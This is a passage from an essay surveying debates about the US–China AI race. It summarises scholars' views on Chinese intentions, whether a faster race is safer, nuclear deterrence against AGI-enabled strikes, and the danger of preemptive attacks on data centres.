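So far "the race" has meant several things. Chinese planners in 2017 wanted productivity and prestige, those who wrote the chip controls wanted a military lead, and Sacks wanted markets. Only Aschenbrenner and the commission clearly meant a race to AGI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies global catastrophic risks, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese government race to superintelligence. He thought China was more interested in applying AI throughout its economy, and that Americans who wanted less regulation stood to gain from claiming otherwise. His account fits the plan Beijing published that August, which was largely about spreading AI through industry and public services. The plan is weaker evidence about secret programmes, and a government can change its mind quickly once a rival seems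 close to superintelligence.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, largely take competition between the United States and China for granted but disagree about its dangers. Their editors did not impose a definition of "race", and cite another article that counts five races between the two countries. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got, and suggests that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the problem because competitors cut corners on safety, as he says companies already do.

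The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not give a country the military dominance that makes AGI look like a prize worth any risk. Even with AGI, he says, a country could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, because it could never rehearse the attack and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons or keep its systems off computer networks. So a country with a huge lead in AI still could not safely invade a nuclear power. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

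But governments act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection. If a country's leaders think a rival is about to build an AGI that could disarm them, they may attack its data centres first, even if Fearon is right and no such AGI is possible. Telling governments that the first AGI will decide everything is therefore risky, whether the aim is to stop the race or to win it. If both sides believe a warning that AGI might escape anyone's control, neither has the same reason to strike first.
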